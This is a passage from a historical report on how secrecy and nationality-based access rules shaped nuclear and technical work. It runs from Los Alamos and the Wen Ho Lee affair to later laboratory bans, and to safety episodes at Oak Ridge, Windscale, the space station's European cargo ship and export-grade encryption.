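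Britain sent about twenty scientists to Los Alamos from December 1943. They worked in nearly every division of the project's most secret laboratory. Several had been born elsewhere in Europe, and Joseph Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. The mission's explosives experts and Geoffrey Taylor, a consultant on fluid motion, brought knowledge that the laboratory's nuclear physicists lacked. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, visited several times under the name Nicholas Baker and helped design the device that started the bomb's chain reaction.

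Nationality rules can misfire, as one did in Britain early in the war. Otto Frisch, a refugee from Austria, could not join secret radar research at Birmingham because he was legally an enemy alien, so he worked on uranium instead. In March 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls, a German-born colleague, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium 235 might be enough for a bomb. Their memorandum started the British atomic program.

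Americans could also fail the Manhattan Project's security checks. The Navy refused to clear Compton because of political petitions he had signed. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research agency, overruled the Navy in February 1942. Bush argued that it was safer to bring physicists of doubtful reliability into the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation, than to leave them outside to speculate. In July 1943 Groves ordered security officers to clear Oppenheimer "irrespective of the information" they had about his past links to communists, because the project could not do without him.

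The officials did not trust everyone they admitted. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum's collection, Groves praised Wigner's intellect but complained that he and Szilard could talk in a language nobody else would understand. British officials found that Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them, and full cooperation took months of negotiation. Officials could still discriminate by nationality under this system by deciding that a foreigner needed to know less.

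### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The act transferred nuclear work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Such information stayed secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

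People often call such information "born secret", because on the usual reading of the act even a physicist who worked out a new bomb design alone at home would possess Restricted Data. Releasing it therefore required a procedure. In November 1945, at Groves's request, a committee of senior scientists including Oppenheimer and Compton had already written rules for declassifying wartime research. Wellerstein calls their report the foundation of all later nuclear declassification policy.

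The act required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to examine the character, associations and loyalty of anyone in the United States who would work with Restricted Data for a contractor. It also prohibited exchanging information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards against its use in weapons were working. In practice, the act ended nearly all nuclear sharing with Britain.

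When Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, many members did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on the bomb and to continue after the war. Officials had applied need-to-know to Congress as well, telling only a few of its leaders about the project. This wartime secrecy helped bring about the break with Britain.

The British government's scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war had to leave. Ernest Titterton, who had special permission to stay longer, was the last to go, in April 1947. Carson Mark, a Canadian mathematician who had arrived with the British mission, stayed because he worked for the Canadian government. He headed the laboratory's theoretical division from 1947 until 1973.

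### Britain's bomb and the return of exchange

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. They might have done so anyway, because Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin wanted one for Britain's standing in the world. William Penney, a member of the Los Alamos mission, led the design. Britain exploded its first bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952. It used plutonium and worked on the same principle as the Nagasaki bomb.

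Despite the American law, Penney and his colleagues kept the knowledge they had gained. Britain mainly lacked factories and experience running them. It had to build its own plants for making plutonium and its own reactors at Windscale, in northwest England, one of which caught fire in 1957. This took money and scarce engineers from a country recovering from war, but it gave Britain a weapons program that did not depend on American permission.

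The United States gained little security from excluding Britain. The Soviet Union, which had received secrets from Los Alamos through spies such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did. The law may have stopped later American work from leaking through Britain, but it could not undo earlier leaks. It also deprived the United States of help from a group that had proved useful during the war, and the two allies spent years solving many of the same problems separately.

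Congress replaced the act in 1954. The new version let private companies work on nuclear power and allowed the government to share civilian technology and some military information with allies, but not weapon designs. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Eisenhower administration pressed for more cooperation with allies. By then Britain had tested hydrogen bombs in the Pacific.

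On July 2, 1958, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. An ally therefore had to build a bomb without American help before the United States would share designs. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement the next day. Britain soon adopted an American hydrogen bomb design. Its earlier exclusion from American weapons work had delayed Britain, but it had also led the country to develop the expertise that made Americans willing to share again.

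### Civilian nuclear work today

The 1954 act is also the basis for Part 810, the Department of Energy's current rule on foreigners in civilian nuclear work. It covers unclassified technology that is not public, for most stages of making, using and reprocessing nuclear fuel, according to the National Law Review. It has its own deemed-export rule, which the department clarified in 2015. American companies can share many kinds of technology with approved countries and report it afterwards, but they need the department's permission in advance for other countries and for more sensitive technology. Thailand became the 51st approved destination in 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026), so an American company can now generally share ordinary commercial reactor technology with a Thai engineer on its staff without advance permission.

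## The weapons laboratories after 1999: visitor bans, suspicion and recruitment

Clearances and need-to-know rules protect classified work at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. By the 1990s, the three also did a great deal of unclassified research, and many of the people doing it were foreign. In 1999, a spy scandal led Congress to limit new visitors from certain countries to the laboratories' public areas.

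### Stolen warhead designs

In 1995 an informant gave the Central Intelligence Agency a secret Chinese document with design information on the W88, the most advanced American warhead, carried by submarine-launched missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair, Chinese intelligence was directing the informant. It is still unclear why Chinese intelligence would want Washington to know what it had learned.

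The Cox Committee, which had also investigated the satellite companies, reported in May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. It judged that China's design information was now "on a par with our own". A month earlier, the intelligence agencies had reached the milder conclusion that espionage had probably accelerated China's weapons program. They did not know whether China had blueprints, and they noted that it had also learned from public sources and its own work. W. K. H. Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, called the committee's allegations largely unsupported. A former committee official replied that nearly all the important findings rested on classified information, which left outsiders unable to settle the dispute.

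President Clinton had meanwhile asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, under former Senator Warren Rudman, to review security at the laboratories. In its June 1999 report, the board accepted the intelligence agencies' estimate of the damage. It called the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, and said department officials had resisted a presidential order on security. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency inside the department. The board wanted to keep the program that brought foreign visitors to the laboratories because it considered the visitors valuable to American science.

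### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The investigators' main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen born in Taiwan. Lee had worked at Los Alamos for 20 years, writing computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. According to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, an Energy Department investigator named Bruno looked at the travel records of 119 employees at Los Alamos and Livermore who had known W88 secrets and had been to China. Bruno picked nine people for further investigation, including Lee and his wife, and said that six of the nine were white. Bruno also denied having called Lee the most likely source of the leak.

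The FBI still concentrated on Lee, although its New Mexico office questioned that focus in January 1999. Los Alamos fired Lee on March 8, just after newspapers reported the suspected theft. By then, investigators had found that he had copied weapons codes from the classified computer network to an open one. They later established that he had also put the codes on portable tapes, which he said were backups.

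In December 1999 the Justice Department charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, some of which carried a possible life sentence, but not with espionage. Lee spent the next nine months in solitary confinement without bail, shackled for part of that time. Meanwhile the government's case weakened. Defense lawyers showed that officials had raised the security classification of the files only after Lee lost his job. At a hearing in August 2000, the weapons expert John Richter testified that 99 percent of the information was publicly available, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee.

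On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defense information, and the judge, James Parker, sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Parker apologized for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held Lee. Prosecutors defended the plea agreement as the best way to find out what had happened to seven missing tapes. FBI agents then searched a landfill where Lee said he had thrown the tapes away, but reportedly did not find them.

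Lee broke the rules on handling weapons data, but no evidence emerged that he had given the W88 design to China. A Justice Department review found that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime". By October 2000 the search for the leak had moved largely to the Pentagon and its contractors.

Congress and the department also argued over whether investigators had singled out Lee for being Chinese. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in April 2001 that the evidence did not support claims of unfair treatment based on national origin. But that inquiry examined only four cases of scientists who had lost their clearances, because the department's ombudsman would not identify others who had complained in confidence (Glanz, 2001, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*, New York Times). An earlier Energy Department commission had collected many more reports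 of bias.

### The moratorium

The Energy Department tightened its own rules before Congress did. In July 1999 it took away the laboratory directors' power to waive security requirements for foreign visitors, and it told cleared employees to report close and continuing contacts with people from "sensitive" countries. It also planned to give lie-detector tests to more than 5,000 employees, but later reduced that number to about 800.

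Some members of Congress wanted to go further, but in June the House voted 266 to 159 against a two-year ban on visitors from sensitive countries. The defense act that became law on October 5 contained a more flexible version, set out in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*. The first of its two parts required a background review, using CIA and FBI records, before a citizen or agent of a sensitive country could enter any nonpublic part of the three weapons laboratories. Congress thought each review should take no more than 15 days.

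The second part was the moratorium, which barred the energy secretary from admitting any of these people starting November 4, 1999. The ban would last until January 3, 2000, or until 45 days after the heads of the FBI, the CIA and the Energy Department's counterintelligence office had each certified that the visitor program was secure, whichever came later.

The secretary could waive the ban for a particular person or delegation in the interest of national security, and could delegate this power only to the department's counterintelligence director. Each month, the secretary had to send Congress a classified report naming everyone admitted and justifying each decision. The ban did not apply to people who already worked for the department or its contractors on October 5 and had passed a background review. Congress also exempted two programs, including joint work on reducing weapons threats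 in the former Soviet Union.

The moratorium restricted people by nationality, as the deemed-export rules did, but more crudely. It covered every subject in the nonpublic areas, whether or not the technology needed a license, and made no exception for green-card holders, whom the export rules treat like citizens. It also did not address the case that had prompted it, since Lee was an American with access to secrets and the moratorium applied to foreigners, almost none of whom had such access.

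### Why weapons laboratories hired foreigners

The Los Alamos Fellows, a group of 72 senior scientists at the laboratory, had tried to prevent such a ban. *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy 1999) sets out their case. The laboratory employed 459 foreign nationals in technical positions, as students, postdoctoral researchers or staff, and they worked only on unclassified projects.

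The Fellows began their argument with the supply of young scientists. They reported that by 1994 foreign nationals were earning 47 percent of American doctorates, and a higher share in some subjects the laboratory needed. The collapse of the American nuclear power industry had left few American-born students interested in nuclear engineering or nuclear materials. When Los Alamos advertised a postdoctoral job in applied nuclear materials research, none of the 24 applicants was a US citizen.

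That advertisement was an extreme case. Of the 340 people who applied for postdoctoral jobs at the laboratory between December 1997 and February 1999, 53 percent were foreign, according to the Fellows. Los Alamos could still have filled most of its posts with Americans, but the Fellows argued that it would have had to accept weaker candidates in many fields and might have found nobody in a few.

The Fellows also explained how the weapons program benefited from open research. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the laboratories had to judge the condition of aging warheads from computer simulations and experiments, which drew on unclassified work in materials, turbulence and radiography. Many scientists came for this open research, and some later moved to weapons work. The Fellows expected that if the laboratory admitted only Americans, professors would take this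 as a sign of declining quality and stop recommending it even to their American students.

Their examples included a Chinese scientist who helped develop a way to make superconducting wire and a Russian postdoc who contributed to unclassified physics for the weapons simulation program. Siegfried Hecker, the laboratory's previous director and a plutonium expert, was a naturalized citizen. The Fellows conceded that foreigners in the open areas could learn secrets indirectly, but thought this would usually require a cleared American to break the rules.

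### Refused offers and departures

The Fellows finished their report on June 4, 1999, four months before the moratorium became law, and it already described losses. In the February selection for the laboratory's most coveted fellowships, all five of the top candidates were foreign. Three of them, one each from Russia, China and India, turned the offers down, and the top two told their sponsors that the situation at the laboratory was the reason. Two acceptances out of five is a poor result for a leading laboratory, but five offers are too few to show a trend.

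David Pines, a senior Los Alamos scientist, wrote in a Newsweek column, *Why Science Can't Be Done in Isolation*, that by his own count the number of top researchers accepting postdoctoral fellowships had fallen by 60 percent. He may have been counting the same offers, since three refusals out of five is also 60 percent. According to a passage from Iris Chang's 2003 history of Chinese Americans, posted by Seton Hall University, Pines also discouraged a brilliant young Chinese scientist from taking a job at the laboratory because he thought the scientist would feel watched.

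Over-compliance also played a part. Some staff who usually supervised postdocs decided not to recruit foreigners, because nobody could tell them whether the new hires would be able to stay. The Fellows complained that the department's category of "sensitive" unclassified information had become so vague that it could cover almost anything, and that foreign staff thought it safer to do nothing than to work on such a subject. The laboratory had also temporarily suspended foreign nationals from work, locked some out of their offices and declined to renew some postdocs' appointments under new criteria.

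In December, The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* reported on Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose work was unclassified. One foreign scientist had left his group, a joint project with Russians was on hold indefinitely, and he had withdrawn an offer to a postdoc he had been recruiting for almost a year. The newspaper also reported that another physicist's Chinese American colleague had retired early and given up classified work because of the atmosphere of suspicion, although the moratorium did not apply to this person. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* reported that Asian American employees had complained to Energy Secretary Bill Richardson that spring about snide remarks and ambiguous warnings.

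Some of the best-known departures appear in several accounts, which can make the losses look larger than they were. At least two sources name Feng Gai, a Chinese chemist who left for the University of Pennsylvania, and the Fellows' list almost certainly includes him anonymously. Chang writes that the department had ordered Gai to stay home while the laboratory set up a new screening system, and that Pennsylvania gave him a professorship and a $400,000 laboratory. Gai said the Lee affair was only part of his reason for leaving.

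A Russian postdoc who studied turbulence also left, for the University of New Mexico. The Fellows wrote that he had badly wanted to stay, but that restrictions on using laboratory money for foreigners had prevented Los Alamos from hiring him. The laboratory's director, John Browne, gave a different account of what seems to be the same case, saying that the laboratory had wanted to hire the postdoc but that he had found the atmosphere wrong. Formal restrictions and a hostile climate can both contribute to one person's departure, and the records rarely show which mattered more.

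### The missing fellowship applicants

In another passage of the book, posted by Seton Hall University, Chang claims that no Chinese graduate students in China, Taiwan or the United States applied for the leading postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos in February 2000, and attributes this to an unofficial boycott. In earlier years, ethnic Chinese candidates had supposedly taken around five of the ten finalists' places.

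Two scholarly groups called on Asian American scientists to boycott the federal laboratories. Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education made the first call in March 2000, according to Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian*, and the Association for Asian American Studies followed in late May. Students who did not apply in February were therefore not responding to either group, though some people may have urged a boycott online before the groups did.

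The closest first-hand evidence is a December 16, 1999 interview with Los Alamos director Browne, published in Physics Today as *Los Alamos Director Talks About Security Problems, Morale, and Recruiting Young Scientists* (2000). Browne said that applications from Chinese and Indian postdocs had "dropped off precipitously" in the last few months, though he allowed that this might be chance. None of the laboratory's newly chosen named fellows came from a sensitive country. Browne did not say that nobody from China had applied. *Secret costs* (Morgan, 2000) notes that the New York Times had also reported, in July 1999, that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying to Los Alamos and accepting jobs there. Chang may have taken the claim from the Times article.

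The claim that half of the earlier finalists were ethnic Chinese is also doubtful. The Fellows reported that about 20 percent of the candidates selected for the most prestigious postdoctoral posts since December 1997 were from sensitive countries. The two shares could differ, because there were more finalists than winners and some ethnic Chinese finalists would have been Americans, but half still looks high.

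The evidence therefore strongly supports a steep fall in Chinese applications that winter, but not a complete absence of applicants. Fear is one possible cause, and the moratorium is another. From November, a new Chinese postdoc needed a personal waiver from the energy secretary, and Richardson did not announce until December 2 that he would begin issuing them. A student with a university offer had good reason to skip Los Alamos even without any anger about Lee.

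### How long the drop lasted

Los Alamos does not seem to have published yearly figures for applications by nationality, which would answer the question directly. The laboratory's total staffing was barely affected. In Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000), Browne said that attrition had not changed appreciably from the previous five years. He blamed losses in fields such as computer science as much on private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets as on security.

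Other laboratory leaders described similar difficulties at a congressional forum in August 2000. *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000) reported that Sandia had hired fewer than 100 people that year, down from more than 400, because of budget problems. Its recruiters were competing with companies that offered stock options at the height of the technology boom. Congress had also cut the share of their budgets that laboratories could spend on research of their own choosing, from 6 percent to 4 percent. These causes would have reduced hiring even without the spy scandal, but they do not explain why applications from China and India in particular fell so suddenly.

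The dispute with Asian American groups lasted longer. In June 2002, Ling-chi Wang, a Berkeley professor of ethnic studies, was still urging Asian Americans not to work at the laboratories (Scharfenberg, 2002, *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence*). That March, Livermore employees had filed a class action alleging discrimination.

The fall in Chinese recruitment was not permanent. In 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that it employed more than 100 Chinese nationals, even though it considered China its greatest espionage threat. The drop could have lasted from one season to several years, and scientists who went elsewhere in 1999 would not have come back when applications recovered.

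### The China Initiative

Better data exist for a later episode in which the government investigated scientists without barring anyone from a laboratory. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than spying. The department ended the program in February 2022.

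In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin on the faculties of American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. But the team also tracked the addresses on published papers and found a steady increase in Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China.

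In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied scientists' output after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began related investigations in 2018. Using the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, they compared Americans who had worked with Chinese partners to those who had worked with partners in other countries. Those with Chinese partners became less productive after the investigations started, and the decline was clearer when the measure accounted for each paper's impact.

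This comparison is much stronger than anything available for Los Alamos because it includes similar scientists whom the investigations did not target. It cannot fully rule out the effects of the pandemic, which kept China closed to visitors for longer than most countries. Both studies still suggest that suspicion can reduce scientific work even when nobody has lost access. The refused fellowships at Los Alamos in early 1999 suggest the same.

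### New limits in 2025 and 2026

Congress imposed another ban at the weapons laboratories in its defense act for 2025. Since April 15, 2025, it has kept citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the nonpublic areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Ambrose (2024), of the American Institute of Physics, reported that the energy secretary can waive the ban case by case and that it does not apply to US citizens or green-card holders.

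The law is narrower than the 1999 moratorium, which covered Indians and had no green-card exemption, but it does not depend on officials certifying that security has improved. Citizens of other sensitive countries still need a background review, according to the text of the law posted by CustomsMobile. In December 2025 Congress adopted further limits on nationals of the same four countries at Energy Department sites, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill that six senators introduced in March 2025, would bar certain foreign nationals from the national laboratories more generally.

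Supporters of such bans can point to Strider (2022), a private intelligence firm, which counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research there. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and Chinese government talent programs recruited thirteen of those. The count shows that China gained trained people who had worked in American government-funded research, but not how many of them took anything secret. The open research they did at Los Alamos was mostly meant for publication.

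The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that studies measurement, has gone further in one respect by also limiting researchers from friendly countries. *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (Boulder Reporting Lab, February 2026) reported that foreign graduate students and postdocs would get access for two years and could apply for one more. The acting director would have to approve every agreement personally. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) protested that the limit would in effect stop any foreign student from completing a doctorate at NIST, since doctorates usually take longer than three years.

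The NIST limit ran from the day a researcher arrived, regardless of subject, whereas a deemed-export rule would have depended on what the researcher was going to learn and which country's technology controls applied. NIST still planned to begin its reviews on March 31 with scientists from countries it considered high risk, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, and it shortened some of their contracts to end on that date. Staff later told Boulder Reporting Lab that the deadline no longer applied but that NIST had not restored the shortened contracts.

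NIST's first public statement said that the policy was meant to safeguard American science but, as Boulder Reporting Lab noted, did not address the scientists' concerns. Most of the evidence of harm comes from anonymous sources. An outside collaborator told Physics Today, for its article *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, that some group leaders were losing eight or more members of their teams. A graduate student said that an experiment a foreign colleague had spent years building would now sit idle for months or lose its parts to other projects.

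## What access rules did to safety practice

Engineers need to know how a system can fail to prevent accidents, and the same knowledge often helps them make the system work better. An engineer who can explain why a satellite launcher crashed can also make a missile more reliable. A chemist who knows how much enriched uranium can safely be kept in one tank knows something about how much a bomb requires. Rules that keep such knowledge from foreigners, uncleared workers or other countries may therefore also keep safety warnings from them.

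The best-known cases come from a wartime uranium plant, a British reactor, the International Space Station and the software that protects web browsing. They differ in the kind of rule involved and in whether people were harmed or engineers only feared harm.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

By 1944 the plants at Oak Ridge were beginning to separate uranium 235, and chemists there would soon be storing it in tanks and boxes. Enough of it in one place starts a chain reaction. In a chemical plant, the burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though it would not cause an explosion like a bomb's. The Army's wartime compartmentalization had kept the people doing the work from learning about this danger.

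The main account of how they found out is *Los Alamos From Below*, a lecture the physicist Richard Feynman gave about thirty years later. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium 235 in its samples, even after Los Alamos sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, an Italian-born physicist, insisted on going to look, although Army policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

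Army officers knew roughly how much uranium 235 a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms. They had concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so they wrongly believed it was safe. They did not know that water slows down neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction, and that slow neutrons split uranium 235 much more easily. In a water solution, less than a kilogram can sustain a chain reaction.

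Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through the wall.

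Before Feynman met the plant's managers and engineers, a colonel sent word that he should tell them what to do but not how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave permission. The boxes behind the wall support Feynman's argument, since a worker who knew only a rule about spacing boxes in a storeroom would have had no reason to check the room next door.

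The simplest remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart. Oak Ridge also set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman came back to review the blueprints, he pointed at a symbol he didn't recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a flaw they had missed.

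Feynman was a famous storyteller, and his remark that the plant "would have blown up" is an exaggeration. Other records support the background. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of Los Alamos, describe the laboratory's isolation from the project's other sites as basic policy and write that it obtained the contacts it needed "only after the most earnest representations". They also list methods of measuring uranium 235 among the questions its chemists had to settle with Oak Ridge. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Christy calculated the critical mass of a uranium 235 solution, meaning the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. These sources do not confirm the visit or the colonel's decision.

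Callihan, a scientist from another Oak Ridge plant, was confident that the designers of K-25, which enriched uranium as a gas, had recognized the danger early and guarded against it as well as they could (*Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, 1985). This account and Feynman's may both be right, because the chemicals Feynman mentions fit the electromagnetic plant better than K-25. Under compartmentalization, staff at one plant could know of a danger that staff at a neighboring plant had never heard of. K-25 began a formal study of the problem in 1945.

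If Feynman's account is broadly correct, need-to-know rules created the danger at Oak Ridge, and a last-minute exception to them averted the harm. Nationality was not the cause, and a strict nationality rule might even have kept out Segrè, who noticed the problem, because he became an American citizen only in 1944.

Informed staff could still have accidents. Los Alamos scientists understood chain reactions as well as anyone, but between July 1945 and May 1946 they lost control of four experiments, and two people died. In *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, Malenfant (1996) blames managers for not requiring effective safety controls and procedures. The last accident happened during an unplanned demonstration, as Louis Slotin performed an assembly by hand with six other people in the room. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) write in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25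 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* that the lessons of these accidents helped shape how later scientists ran such experiments.

Oak Ridge had its own criticality accident in 1958, when the danger was no longer secret. *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident*, an article from Y-12, the former electromagnetic plant, describes how uranium solution leaked into overhead pipes and drained out where workers expected water. A worker named Clark saw flashes across the ceiling and thought they came from welding. Telling staff about chain reactions had removed one cause of accidents, but leaks and poor procedures could still cause others.

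### The fire at Windscale

Some accounts partly blame the worst nuclear accident in British history on the 1946 act that shut Britain out of American nuclear work. On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale found that uranium fuel was burning in one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. Radioactive iodine escaped, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

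The reactors contained large stacks of graphite to slow neutrons. The neutrons also knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can later escape suddenly as heat. This is called Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who predicted the effect during the Manhattan Project. Operators at Windscale periodically heated the graphite above its usual temperature to release the energy gradually, and the fire started during one of these heatings.

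Hanford's reactors had been running since 1944, so American engineers had several years of experience with irradiated graphite before Windscale's first reactor started in 1950. Full access to their data would probably have helped the British, but they could not simply have copied American procedures, because Hanford cooled its reactors with water and Windscale used air.

The exclusion was also incomplete. In January 1948 the American and British governments agreed to exchange information again in a few areas, including health and safety. Unexplained heating at Windscale in 1952 alerted the operators to the stored energy, and by 1957 they had released it deliberately several times. American and British scientists both presented results on irradiated graphite at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. The British had known about the hazard for at least five years when the fire broke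 out.

William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, chaired the official inquiry. It concluded that the operators had applied a second round of heating too soon and too quickly. They had also lacked a detailed manual for the procedure, and their temperature sensors were in the wrong places to find the hottest parts of the reactor. Later researchers have disagreed about what caught fire first. American data might have led to a better manual, but Britain could have installed more sensors without American permission.

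The 1946 act may have contributed indirectly to the serious harm at Windscale. Britain was building a hydrogen bomb without American help, partly to persuade Washington to share nuclear secrets again, and managers were using the reactor to make tritium for the bomb as well as plutonium. The schedule left little room for caution. But the pressure came from Britain's decision to have the weapon, which the government might well have wanted even if the United States had shared more, so Britain's exclusion was at most a background cause.

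The act more clearly affected what others learned from the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to persuade Congress to resume nuclear cooperation, which the act had restricted to protect weapons information. He feared that Penney's findings would make the British look incompetent, so the government published a shorter account and kept the full report secret until 1988.

### The space station and Europe's cargo ship

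In 2005 Congress ordered an independent review of anything that might destroy the International Space Station, harm its crew or force them to abandon it. NASA appointed a task force under Tommy Holloway, a former manager of the station program, and it reported in February 2007. The task force found the program "robust and sound" on safety and crew health, according to the executive summary reprinted in SpaceRef's *Final Report of the International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force* (2007). But it called the ITAR restrictions on NASA "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operations" of the station.

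Most of the people who operated the space station for NASA worked for contractors, and they had to deal directly with their counterparts in the partner countries. The station's hardware was under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, but the cargo ships then in development were on the Munitions List. Before discussing these ships with a foreign space agency, each American contractor needed a technical assistance agreement signed by that agency. The State Department sometimes approved these agreements with so many limits that managers could not adapt to new problems.

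The matter was urgent because the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed 20-ton European cargo ship, was due to fly itself to the station and dock on its first mission. Two earlier spacecraft with new automatic rendezvous systems had run into trouble. A Japanese satellite needed a month of repairs in orbit, and NASA's DART collided with its target. Control centers in Toulouse, Moscow and Houston had to coordinate the ATV's flight across different languages. The task force listed export limits on data and conversation among several reasons for calling the plan "ambitious".

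The task force did not estimate how much the ITAR increased the risk of a collision. It did report a 55 percent chance that debris or micrometeoroids would pierce the completed station within ten years and a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe. It also noted that the ATV's designers had built it so that two separate failures would not endanger the station. The task force wrote that delays and "potential loss of hardware" were possible if the government did not relax the export rules.

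American law was only part of the problem, because some foreign partners were refusing to sign the agreements. André Farand, an export-control specialist at the European Space Agency, explained why to SpaceNews in April 2007. The treaty-like agreements among the station's partners let government employees exchange data, which had been enough for 15 years. Since 2004, however, American companies had also been asking the agency to sign technical assistance agreements, some of which would have overridden its legal immunity as an international organization.

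Each company wrote its own agreement, often with the most restrictive terms it could imagine needing. Some agreements covered only the countries where the agency's station staff had offices. If those staff had signed, they could not have discussed the work with their headquarters in Paris or with a Spanish colleague. Farand said that some of the agency's contractors had signed agreements that prevented them from talking to the agency. This was over-compliance, since the companies had chosen the wording. But changing an agreement could take months, even to correct an address.

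NASA worked around the restrictions by training more civil servants for the ATV's flight, since existing exemptions let them give foreign partners certain technical data that contractors could not. The civil servants were to work alongside the contractors rather than replace them. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, told SpaceNews that NASA could get by without contractors, but that an all-civil-servant team would provide less support than he wanted.

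The task force's concern about emergencies remained. Berger (2007), in *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission*, reported that Gerstenmaier was still worried in May about how openly NASA could share data if something went wrong during the flight. Gerstenmaier accepted that some export controls were necessary but thought they sometimes did more harm than good.

The ATV launched on March 9, 2008, spent several weeks practicing approach and escape maneuvers at a safe distance, and docked without incident on April 3. The four later ATVs also docked safely. The first flight had been planned for mid-2007. In early 2007, Flight International's *Report recommends that NASA be exempt from ITAR* mentioned a likely delay, along with unresolved engineering and scheduling questions from a safety review that January. The delay gave NASA more time to prepare than the task force had expected.

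The harm to safety at the station was feared but not observed. The safe docking does not disprove the task force's warning, because NASA had trained civil servants to avoid the problem. But Farand knew of no major delivery to the station that the dispute over agreements had seriously delayed. The documented effect was lost time and effort that NASA's engineers could have spent on the flight itself.

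### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Software engineers put weak encryption into their products to meet the export limits of the 1990s, and unlike the workers at Oak Ridge, they knew about the danger.

Web browsers and websites begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. An American website had to accept weak encryption to serve foreign customers who had export versions of the browser, so programmers added "export-grade" options to the shared standards and to software on both sides. These included 512-bit public keys. Public keys must be much longer than the keys that encrypt the messages, because mathematicians know faster ways to break them than trying every possibility. In 1999 a research team needed several months and hundreds of computers to break a 512-bit key.

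After the January 2000 rules, few companies had reason to offer export-grade encryption. But many websites and programs kept it, because removing it might have cut off users with old software and keeping it seemed harmless. Meanwhile, computers became much faster, and by 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in hours with about $100 of rented computing.

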